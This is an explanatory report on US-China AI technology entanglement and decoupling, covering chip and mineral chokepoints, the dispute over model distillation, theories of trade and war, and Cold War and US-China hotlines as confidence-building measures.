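# Reducing the Risks of Technology Entanglement and Decoupling Between Major Powers in AI

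## What technology entanglement and decoupling mean, and where AI stands

Technology entanglement is two countries' dependence on each other's technology, firms, researchers and supplies. Decoupling is the deliberate reduction of that dependence, in part or in whole. In AI, both terms nearly always refer to the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, which buy from each other, train each other's scientists and learn from each other's models. Over the past decade, both governments have worked to cut some of these ties while keeping others. Close ties give each country chances to spy on or pressure the other. Decoupling reduces trade and shared research, as well as some of the contact through which each government learns what the other is doing. Diplomats and researchers have proposed ways to reduce both kinds of risk, including hotlines, joint testing of AI models and conditional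 chip sales.

### Where the words came from

The term "entanglement" came into AI policy largely through the analyst Elsa Kania. Kania's 2018 brief for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, *Technological entanglement*, disputed the idea of an AI arms race. Kania wrote that the United States and China were competing, but that investment and joint work still connected their businesses, technology firms and researchers. Kania saw a "dual-use dilemma" in these ties because the openness that makes research productive also lets the Chinese party-state use civilian work for military and surveillance purposes.

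The ties of that period were large. China Brief's *Technological Entanglement?*, from December 2017, put Chinese investment in US technology companies at $19 billion over 641 deals between 2012 and mid-2017. American private equity was meanwhile helping to fund ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent were setting up AI laboratories and research partnerships in the United States, and Google had just opened one in China. (Nuclear strategists use the same word for something else. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) mean by it the mixing of nuclear with non-nuclear forces, as in missiles that can carry either kind of warhead.)

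"Decoupling" is the more contested term. In the Carnegie Endowment report *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022), Jon Bateman explained that people use it in two senses. The strong sense is a total technological divorce, which Bateman thought only a few radical voices wanted. The weak sense, which Bateman used, is the marginal reduction of interdependence that was already under way. The report covers finished products and the parts, raw materials, data, know-how, people and money that go into them.

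Bateman sorted the American debate into three camps. Restrictionists think technology ties mostly favour Beijing and want drastic cuts. Cooperationists think the ties mostly benefit America and doubt that restrictions work. Centrists, including Bateman, want a few precise controls and heavy investment at home. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, complained in the foreword that many people in Washington favoured a partial separation but were unclear, when pressed, about whether that meant 15 percent of the ties or 85 percent.

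De-risking is meant to answer that question by cutting only the ties judged dangerous and keeping the rest. Ursula von der Leyen (2023) made it European Commission policy in *Speech by President von der Leyen on EU-China relations*, with the phrase "de-risk – not de-couple". The plan was to keep talking to Beijing while stress-testing Europe's economic dependencies, and then possibly to limit investment in a small number of technologies with military uses. MERICS, in *De-risking viewed from China + EU anti-coercion instrument*, summed up the Chinese reception as "glass half empty, glass half full". The mixed response is understandable, since de-risking is itself a partial decoupling. A company that can no longer buy a chip because of an export ban sees the ban as decoupling, even if the official who signed it considers it de-risking.

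### Who depends on whom

AI rests on several layers of supply, and the balance of dependence differs from one to the next.

China is weakest in the machines that make chips. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon, and American firms supply much of the other equipment. Lithography is a chokepoint, a supply that one country controls and others cannot soon replace. Chinese toolmakers are gaining market share in other equipment. Chinese-made machines accounted for about 35 percent of the tools installed at chip plants in China in 2025, up from about 25 percent a year earlier, according to Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. The Korean reporter 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, cites a Chinese research firm's figure of only about 23 percent for the domestic share of spending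 on new equipment. The two figures suggest that Chinese suppliers are winning orders for the cheaper machines while the expensive ones still come from abroad.

Companies that sell chipmaking tools to China also depend on it for revenue. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Lam Research, an American toolmaker, earned 35 percent of its revenue, or $2.89 billion, in China in the quarter to 27 September 2026, down from 43 percent a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026).

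ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned in October that a bill in the US Congress to restrict the company's Chinese sales further would speed up China's development of rival machines. ASML would be expected to argue this, since a fifth of its sales are at stake. But Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, judged that Chinese lithography makers had made no significant progress and lacked motivation. His remark lends the warning some support, because a ban would supply that motivation.

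The American company Nvidia designs the chips that many developers prefer for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in an interview on 20 November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the best chip China may buy under licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also reported "a paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers, who he said were trying to build up their own chip industry and were "probably many years behind". Bessent has a policy to defend, but if both remarks are right, China is accepting worse hardware now to be less dependent later.

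Chinese developers have also been able to use advanced chips by renting compute, the processing that AI chips do, in data centres outside China. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict this as well on 16 November 2026. At this layer, almost all the technical dependence is on the Chinese side.

China holds the chokepoint in critical minerals. In 2023, von der Leyen said the European Union relied on China for 98 percent of its rare earths, 97 percent of its lithium and 93 percent of its magnesium. She also recalled what had happened to Japan's rare-earth imports when tension rose in the East China Sea a decade earlier. These figures are European and more than three years old, so they are better evidence of China's strong position than of America's exposure to it.

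Models create dependence in both directions. Chinese labs release many of theirs as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and American companies build products on them. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), also in Global Times, reports that nearly 200 US startups have urged Washington not to cut off that access. It also cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models. In the week to 6 September 2026, Chinese models drew more use there than American ones for the nineteenth week running, and four of the five most-used models were Chinese. These figures don't represent the whole market well because they exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, but they do show that American dependence on Chinese models is real. Chinese labs, in turn,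 train on the outputs of American models, which is the subject of the distillation dispute below.

Researchers are the oldest tie between the United States and China in AI. Fox (2020), in *An Entwined AI Future*, reported that more than 160,000 Chinese students were studying science, technology, engineering and mathematics at US universities, roughly double the number a decade before. Up to 90 percent of Chinese students who earned doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years. About three quarters of the Chinese authors presenting at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, worked outside China, mainly in America. Fox concluded that wholesale decoupling would cut the United States off from a major source of its talent. These figures predate most of the break between the two countries, but Fox noted that Washington was already gradually restricting the entry of Chinese graduate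 students.

Joint papers give a later measure. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American papers and has kept that place since. However, the yearly series leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data are incomplete, so it stops before the latest chip and model disputes. China's lead also applies only to the minority of American AI safety research that has foreign co-authors.

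Such work has sometimes benefited everyone. In 2015, a team at Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft set up in China in 1998, introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced what deep learning could do.

### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer puts questions to a stronger "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers and trains a smaller "student" model on them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents on the practice for an investigation that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. A former Alibaba engineer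 said distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can use it many times. The student does not acquire all of the teacher's abilities, and its developers still need advanced chips.

The practice is legal and common around the world, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use when the aim is to build a competing model.

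On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies turned a commercial grievance into a national-security accusation. The joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accused the six of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, over millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They described the methods in some detail:

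- Developers reach American models through a grey market of proxies, or "transfer stations", that hide where a request comes from.
- Companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams.
- Software switches automatically to another route when a provider blocks one.

The agencies advised American labs to look for such patterns, share their findings with each other, and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation.

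The agencies' largest claim was that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. The advisory offers little that an outsider could check, and some of its dates conflict. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train its R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 a month later, well after DeepSeek had released R1. This conflict doesn't refute the broader charge, but it is a reason to want the underlying evidence.

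Beijing responded the next day. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson quoted by Chen and Li called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the allegations as a pretext to act against Chinese firms. The ministry had already claimed in July that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", ABC News reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Chinese position was a little softer in private. A US official told Reuters that Chinese regulators at a July meeting defended the technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitment.

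The same US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. EconoTimes pointed out in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) that neither the agencies' disclosures nor Anthropic's quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector, so the published numbers cannot settle the disagreement. The number of tokens taken from Claude, for example, does not measure how much they improved Moonshot's Kimi K3.

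Much of the policy depends on which account is right. If Washington is right, Chinese labs depend heavily on American models, and shutting them out would widen the gap. The Shanghai researchers had a related worry, that too much distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. If the other account is right, a crackdown would add little to the American lead and would still damage goodwill. American officials also have a military concern that applies whatever the size of the gap. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes another Reuters review, of more than 80 papers and patents, which found Chinese military researchers training defence systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

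### What the two governments say they want

Bessent said in the November interview that the United States does not want to decouple economically from China: "We just need to de-risk." Bessent also wants American labs to keep their lead, as the best defence against cyberattackers using "dangerous" Chinese models, and said in September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". The second aim makes the first harder to achieve. If falling behind is the risk, almost any tie that helps Chinese AI counts as dangerous, and de-risking in AI can come close to full decoupling.

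In 2017, China's government set out to make the country the world's "premier AI innovation center" by 2030. Its spokespeople now pair self-reliance with calls for cooperation and open development. Von der Leyen, a critic, read the strategy as making China less dependent on the world and the world more dependent on China. She quoted President Xi Jinping's earlier call to tighten foreign supply chains' dependence on China as a "countermeasure and deterrent capability". On this evidence, both governments object only to their own dependence on others.

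### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that lowers the risk of unintended conflict by making a rival's actions easier to understand. It need not limit what either side may build or own, and it does not require the two to trust each other beforehand. Bucknall and colleagues give an example from outside AI, the Open Skies Treaty, under which member states fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The aircraft carry agreed types of sensors, and the observed country may inspect the aircraft before it takes off or supply one of its own. The flights let each military observe the other regularly, so it has less need to guess. In AI, a comparable measure could be as small as one government promptly telling another that a system has malfunctioned and that nobody intended the result as an attack.

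## How close ties and sharp separation each create danger

Countries that depend on each other rarely do so equally. In *Weaponized interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) built a theory of coercion on that imbalance. Networks for payments, data and parts tend to grow around a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub, and the domestic institutions to use that authority, can monitor what passes through or shut an adversary out. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. They tested the idea on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments.

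### What close ties make possible

Both Washington and Beijing have used the chokepoint effect in AI. The United States pressed the Netherlands and Japan into matching its limits on chipmaking equipment, as Pham and Scholten (2026) recount in *The Chain of Peace*. China has responded with export controls on rare earths, and in 2025 it claimed authority over dealings outside its borders.

A chokepoint tends to weaken with use, because each use gives the target another reason to build a substitute. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) looks back at CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, and examines whether controls on China are as effective as their advocates claim.

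Equipment already running in the buyer's country can be used for spying and tampering. A supplier that updates a machine remotely may also be able to read its data or switch it off. ASML and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, have reportedly developed a way to disable lithography machines remotely if a hostile power takes the factories. That switch is meant to protect Taiwan, but any buyer of foreign equipment could reasonably wonder what else a supplier can turn off. AI services create exposure through ordinary use, because the company hosting a model receives any code and documents its customers enter.

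Civilian research also has military uses. Chinese defence researchers trained systems on the outputs of American models without needing a military partner in America.

A single flaw can also hurt both countries at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. China largely escaped because few organisations there used the product. AI could spread defects in a similar way, since American startups build on Chinese open-weight models and Chinese developers train on American models' answers. Separation protects against this because unrelated systems seldom fail in the same way at the same time.

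### What separation takes away

A government learns a good deal about a rival without spying when their companies trade and their scientists write papers together. If those ties end, it has to guess at what it used to learn through them.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks this kind of guessing is the main danger on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Kreps makes the case in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND, an American research organisation. The argument starts from the security dilemma, in which a state that can't tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive assumes the worst and builds up its own. The rival sees the build-up and does the same, until each fears that waiting will leave it facing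 a stronger enemy. Outsiders struggle to assess progress in AI because it lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters, whereas they could at least count nuclear missiles.

Kreps concludes that a fast race could be safer than a slow, opaque one, provided rivals can follow each other's test results and use of compute. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same collection, considers speed itself dangerous because competitors cut corners. By 2025, companies typically described outside testing that lasted days or weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a finished model back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also stated in their safety policies that they might relax safeguards if others did.

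Brundage's evidence comes from companies in one market, so it only suggests how governments would behave. Still, companies that can read each other's safety policies already face this pressure, and two countries that can't see each other's work would have even less reason to hold back. Kreps and Brundage disagree about speed, but decoupling looks bad on both views because it removes the openness that Kreps's fast race requires and adds to the rivalry that worries Brundage.

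Separation also duplicates spending. The United States has allocated more than $50 billion to domestic chip factories through the CHIPS and Science Act, and China's current five-year plan makes self-sufficiency in advanced chips and AI a central aim. Brundage argues that if the supply chain splits, methods for tracking compute that work on one country's chips may not work on the other's, and that countries that need each other less have less reason to negotiate.

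Separation can also cause safety practices to diverge. Engineers who share no tests or suppliers may disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability. American and Chinese officials would then have little reason to rely on assurances from each other's laboratories that a model is safe.

### Whether trade restrains war

Liberal theorists argue that trade discourages war because war would destroy trade that both sides value. If they are right, decoupling makes war more likely. Realists answer that dependence is a weakness, which a state may try to escape by seizing the resources it lacks. Jack Snyder's review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2015) finds considerable evidence for both claims.

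Snyder was reviewing a book by Dale Copeland, who tries to reconcile them. Copeland argues that leaders care less about the trade they have now than about the trade they expect. A state that expects open markets accepts dependence, because trade makes it richer and eventually stronger. If it comes to expect restrictions, it foresees decline and starts to see force as a way to avoid it. *When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland, 2022) gives Japan as the main example. Japan let its dependence on foreign trade grow from 1880 to 1930. In the 1930s, the other great powers closed their markets, and Japan expanded to secure supplies. That expansion gave Britain and America new grounds for restrictions, which ended in the American oil embargo of 1941.

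Copeland saw a parallel in Taiwan, which then supplied more than 90 percent of China's high-tech chips. If China expected the United States to cut off those chips, it might take the island while it still could. Copeland advised the United States to assure China that it would keep receiving Taiwanese chips, though not the machines that make them.

Washington did close to the opposite two months after Copeland's essay appeared, when it restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips, including those made in Taiwan. China has not attacked. It has worked to replace foreign suppliers and develop its own export controls. One case can't refute a claim about likelihood, but it shows that gloomy expectations can lead a country to replace its suppliers instead of going to war.

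Pham and Scholten's explanation is that Japan could capture oil fields and pump the oil, but an army that captured TSMC's factories would still need Dutch lithography machines, German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals. They conclude that reliance on supplies nobody can seize or replace deters war, and that the volume of trade matters much less.

The wider evidence is mixed. Copeland's book examined 40 cases involving great powers between 1790 and 1991. Economic ties mattered in about 30 of them, and Copeland found that the expectations theory fitted almost all of those, while realist theory fitted a third and liberal theory a tenth. Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, object that the cases are nearly all conflicts. The list leaves out quarrels that trade kept from becoming crises, so the method is biased against the liberal view.

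Morelli and Sonno ran their own test on nearly 220,000 observations of pairs of countries. They measured how much of each pair's total imports came from the other member of the pair. Pairs that depended more on each other had fewer military disputes. That supports the liberals, with two qualifications that matter for the United States and China:

- The effect weakened with distance, and the Pacific is wide.
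- In a smaller sample, the effect was clear only where the two countries relied to a similar degree on foreign parts for their exports. Where one relied much more than the other, the effect was too weak to distinguish from zero.

The second result could be due to chance, because the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its margin of error. Morelli and Sonno call the analysis preliminary.

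Export controls need to be predictable, but American policy has moved in both directions. Washington lifted its limits on chip-design software in July 2025 and eased licensing for Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, then moved in November to restrict Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad, while Congress considered tighter limits on ASML. Bessent reported that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, which is roughly what Copeland's theory would predict. A company that expects to lose its supply next year has good reason to start switching suppliers now, even if it has a valid licence.

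Pham and Scholten recommend narrow controls with expiry dates and published conditions for lifting them. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) gives a reason for Washington to accept such limits. In its model, a stronger state may hold back a weaker one's growth because it fears for its own security, and the weaker one may prefer to fight. The risk of war rises when institutions do little to restrain the stronger state.

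The other side also has a serious case. Copeland concedes that open trade can help a rival catch up and become a long-term threat. Pham and Scholten admit that their advice assumes the danger of war over Taiwan is spread over many years. Someone who expects the danger to peak soon could reasonably prefer the largest possible lead now.

### Poor information and promises that nobody can trust

War is costly, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why they sometimes fail. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, and state A would win a war with probability p. War would cost A an amount a and its rival, B, an amount b. A prefers any share above p − a to war, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than p + b. If p is 0.6 and each side's cost is 0.1, both prefer any deal that gives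 A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war.

The range of possible deals is as wide as the two powers' combined costs of fighting. Those costs include lost trade, so decoupling narrows the range but does not close it. Something else must stop the two powers from reaching a deal, and Fearon finds two convincing explanations for what that is.

One danger is poor information. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and each has a motive to exaggerate. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, many Russians thought Japan's army was weak. Japan could not correct them, because Russia had no reason to believe a boast, and Japan could not prove its strength without revealing how it planned to win. A country with a powerful AI cyberweapon would face the same problem, since a demonstration would show its rival which vulnerabilities to fix.

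Talking may not help rivals avoid war. Fearon proves that in a simple bargaining model, letting one side send messages about its willingness to fight, which it loses nothing by sending, changes neither the other side's demand nor the risk of war. A side unwilling to fight could send the same messages, so the other side has no reason to believe them. Information reassures a rival when it can be checked or would be hard to fake.

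The other explanation is a promise that nobody can trust, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. It can cause war even when both sides know everything. Suppose A is growing stronger. It would like to promise B that it won't exploit its future strength, but no court or police force will hold it to that. B may then attack while it still has a chance, because it fears the terms it will have to accept later. In Fearon's model, B attacks when

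δp₂ − p₁ > b(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and from the next period on, and δ is how much each side values the next period relative to this one. Suppose each period is a year and δ is 0.9. If A's chances rise from 50 to 56 percent, B attacks only if war would cost it less than 0.4 of a year's worth of everything in dispute. If they rise to 58 percent, B attacks at any cost below 2.2 years' worth, so two more percentage points raise the limit more than fivefold.

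The problem is worse when the thing under negotiation is itself a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. AI chips pose the same problem because each one sold adds to the buyer's future strength. But Fearon notes that this kind of bargain should break down only when the smallest possible concession shifts the balance sharply. Unlike an island, which changes hands all at once, chips can be sold in small lots, with each new lot depending on what the buyer did with the last.

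How far this applies to AI depends on how large a jump in power AI could produce. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state nears superintelligence. Fearon is more sceptical in the RAND collection, contending that AGI will give no country a perfect defence or a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. If that is right, AI would change a state's chance of winning a war much less than talk of a decisive lead implies. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on what they believe. A false belief that a rival is about to pull ahead could still start a preventive war, though better information could correct that belief.

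### Why civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart

Some technologies are easier to control than others. An article in War on the Rocks explains why with a contrast taken from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and visible from above, while a fermenter looks much the same whether it is making beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe look at two properties of a technology: how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, and how widely the technology is used across the economy and the armed forces. The second determines how much else an inspector would see. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, but an inspector at a power station learns little about the country's other forces. AI's military and civilian uses are also hard to tell apart,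 and AI is used widely across the economy and the armed forces. In the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where a thorough inspection would expose algorithms, training data and military plans that no government wants a rival to see.

The superpowers had similar trouble in space. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed to produce a ban on anti-satellite weapons, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it.

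Politics can make civilian and military technology even harder to tell apart. *Dual-use security dilemma and the U.S.-China AI technology race* (Kot, 2025) traces how changes in state control over private companies, and in the ties between civilian and military industries, have shaped American threat assessments and export controls on China since the 1990s. On this account, Beijing could reassure Washington somewhat by loosening its control over companies, even if the technology stayed the same.

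The blurred line between civilian and military AI makes both of Fearon's problems worse. A rival that sees a new data centre can't tell what it is for, so it plans for the worst, and the owner can't easily prove that the purpose is peaceful. Promises also become less credible, because a government might keep its word for years and then break it overnight. Vaynman and Volpe think AI could cut the time needed to turn a civilian system to military use from months to hours.

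The line between civilian and military AI could become clearer, as it did with rockets. Space rockets and long-range missiles looked alike in the early 1960s. By the 1970s, the missiles sat in hardened silos while the space rockets stood above ground, because planners wanted different things from them. Militaries could likewise run AI on separate hardware and networks that outsiders can recognise.

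Brundage is more hopeful about monitoring than Vaynman and Volpe, because frontier models need huge quantities of chips from very few suppliers. Vaynman and Volpe say that AI lacks such chokepoints, and cite DeepSeek's progress despite American controls. Their claim is hard to accept for hardware, given ASML's position in the chip supply chain, but it is more plausible for models, which anyone can copy once they are public.

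### Matching dangers to tools

A tool can lower these dangers by changing what each government knows, how long it has to respond, what it would lose by cheating, or how exposed it is to a foreign supplier. The loss from cheating depends partly on the chance of getting caught.

| Danger | What would have to change | Kind of tool |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's government cuts off a vital product | Exposure to the supplier | Second sources and stockpiles; sales on conditions published in advance |
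| A supplier spies through its product or disables it | Exposure to the supplier; knowledge of what the product does | Inspection and isolation of foreign technology |
| A rival's military uses civilian chips or research | Cost of cheating | Conditional chip sales with checks on location and use |
| One flaw harms both countries | Knowledge of the flaw; time to respond | Joint testing; incident notification |
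| A government mistakes an accident for an attack | Knowledge; time to respond | Hotline; incident notification |
| Each side assumes the worst about hidden work | Knowledge that the other side can check | Information sharing; joint testing |
| Safety practices drift apart | Knowledge of the other side's methods | Shared safety research; joint testing |
| A country expects to lose its supplies and considers force | Exposure to sudden changes in the supplier's policy | Stable export rules with clear conditions for lifting them |
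| Each side races because it expects the other to cheat | Cost of cheating | Verified limits on AI development |
| Civilian AI turns military faster than a rival can react | Knowledge; time to respond; cost of cheating | Rules that keep military AI recognisable; verification |

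## Hotlines between rival governments

A hotline is a standing line for urgent messages between two governments. When a missile test goes wrong or a fleet moves for a harmless reason, the government responsible can use it to explain quickly, before its rival settles on a worse explanation. Fearon's point about messages that a dishonest sender could send just as easily applies here too, so a hotline can't show that the sender is honest. But the sender can often include details that the rival can check, such as a ship's position and heading.

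### How the Washington–Moscow line works

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, letters between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to transmit and translate. Khrushchev had his agreement to withdraw the missiles read out on Radio Moscow, partly to save time. *Hotline Is Adopted Between the United States and the Soviet Union* (Watt, 2023) traces the first hotline to these delays.

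The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963. Its text, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) as *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), requires each government to keep its end of the line working continuously and to deliver messages from the other country's leader promptly to its own leader. According to an FAS history of the talks, the United States wanted to reserve the line for emergencies that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy.

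The hotline between Washington and Moscow began as teletype machines joined by a wire telegraph circuit and a radio circuit, not the red telephone of popular culture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013). Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that the negotiators chose text over voice because it gave leaders time to read carefully before replying, while phone calls would depend too much on hurried interpreting. Text still cut the delay in messages from hours to minutes. Fax machines later replaced the teletypes, and email replaced fax in 2008.

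A declassified Pentagon paper, U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977), sets out how an American message travelled:

1. The president approved the text, either directly or through the secretary of state, the defense secretary or the national security adviser.
2. The White House sent it to the military command centre in the Pentagon by a secure link or by courier.
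3. The duty officer there called the White House Situation Room to confirm that the text was authentic and that the president had approved it.
4. Operators transmitted it to Moscow in English.

A message of two or three sentences could go out within five minutes of approval. Soviet messages arrived in Russian, and the Pentagon's translators usually took about ten minutes to translate them. The duty officer alerted the Situation Room while they worked. The leaders could therefore be asleep when a message came in, as long as an operator, a translator and someone with the authority to wake them were awake.

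The operators in Washington and Moscow were in contact every hour, which kept them practised and would have let them notice a fault quickly. Crews also tested a reserve terminal in Maryland each month. The Americans did not know how messages got from the Moscow terminal to the general secretary, Leonid Brezhnev, but they knew from experience that messages reached him very quickly.

A protocol that took effect in March 1977 made the most urgent messages even faster to send. Both sides held the full text of six agreed messages, so the sender needed to transmit only the word "ATOM" and a number.

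| Number | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained event may involve a nuclear detonation |
| 222 | Missile-warning systems have detected unidentified objects |
| 333 | Something is interfering with missile-warning systems or their communications |
| 444 | An unarmed missile has gone astray and may leave the sender's territory |
| 555 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred, and the sender wants the other side to clarify its actions |
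| 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred, and the sender wants to prevent a misreading of its own actions |

A government that received 222, 333 or 555 had to urgently send back any relevant information it had. The codes saved drafting and translation, but they may have helped most by settling in advance what counted as an emergency and how the other side had to respond.

### What the line did in 1967 and 1973

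When Israel and its Arab neighbours went to war in June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged messages over the hotline. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, on the fourth day, Johnson told Kosygin that American carrier aircraft were on their way to investigate. Soviet ships were watching the American fleet and might otherwise have mistaken the flight for an attack on Egypt. This is close to the ideal use of a hotline, because the message explained one visible movement and Soviet forces could watch what the aircraft did next.

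The two governments used the line again during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. But Brezhnev sent the war's most alarming message, a warning that Soviet troops might intervene alone, through the Soviet ambassador in Washington. The United States responded by raising the alert level of its forces around the world. Both governments chose these other ways to make their point even though a good line was available.

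It is hard to establish how often leaders used the line. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) counts dozens of uses during the Cold War and quotes a US defense secretary who in 1983 called it "invaluable in major crises". The U.S. Department of Defense paper says the line was used infrequently after 1967 and that presidents had disclosed only that year's exchanges. Both accounts could be right, since one crisis can produce many messages. Nobody can show that the line prevented a war, but in 1977 the Pentagon was confident that a message would get the Soviet leader's immediate attention.

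### Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Washington and Moscow used a separate channel from the leaders' hotline for routine business. Under a 1987 agreement, each set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, staffed around the clock. The centers exchange standard notices, such as advance warning of a ballistic missile launch and the data that arms treaties require. A State Department official directs the American center, and the deputy is a senior military officer, usually from the Air Force, according to Karson and Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

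Most of these notices are routine, so the staff learn each other's formats and habits from events that alarm nobody, and no politician has to decide whether to accept a notice. The centres can't replace talks between leaders, but they reduce the number of surprises leaders have to discuss.

### The lines between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began negotiating a hotline between their presidents after their 1996 confrontation over Taiwan and agreed on it in April 1998. President Bill Clinton said the hotline would make it easier "to confer at a moment's notice" (Pacific Forum, 2022).

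The first serious test came in May 1999, when American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war with Yugoslavia. President Jiang Zemin refused Clinton's call for several days, according to Freeman and McFarland, and China suspended military contacts.

In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft, forcing it to land on the Chinese island of Hainan. Freeman and McFarland report that China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador. Pacific Forum says the silence lasted 24 hours and quotes an embassy official who called it "the day of phone calls not returned". Karson and Koh count this among the unanswered calls on the leaders' hotline, but Pacific Forum says that nobody used that line. If so, the problem went beyond the hotline, because China was not answering ordinary diplomatic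 calls.

The two militaries agreed to set up their own line, the Defense Telephone Link, in February 2008. Patterson, in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*, notes that it took years of talks and a direct appeal from President George W. Bush to President Hu Jintao. It works quite differently from the Moscow line. One defence ministry asks the other in writing for a secure call between two named officials, and gives the reason and a proposed time. An annex on military crises, published by the USC US-China Institute, sets these rules:

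- The side that wants a routine call should give 48 hours' notice. In a crisis, it may ask without notice.
- The other side should accept or decline in writing within 24 hours.
- If the official requested is unavailable, either side may propose a substitute, including someone more junior.
- Officials from both sides should review all proposed calls once a year.

The 48-hour rule has a crisis exception, so it can't explain the silences. Critics, including Karson and Koh, often describe the 48 hours as a fixed delay. An Associated Press report carried by The Standard gives the receiving side 48 hours or more to respond, but notes that nothing prevents an immediate conversation. A larger weakness is that the whole mechanism is voluntary, and a government that promptly refuses to talk still complies with it.

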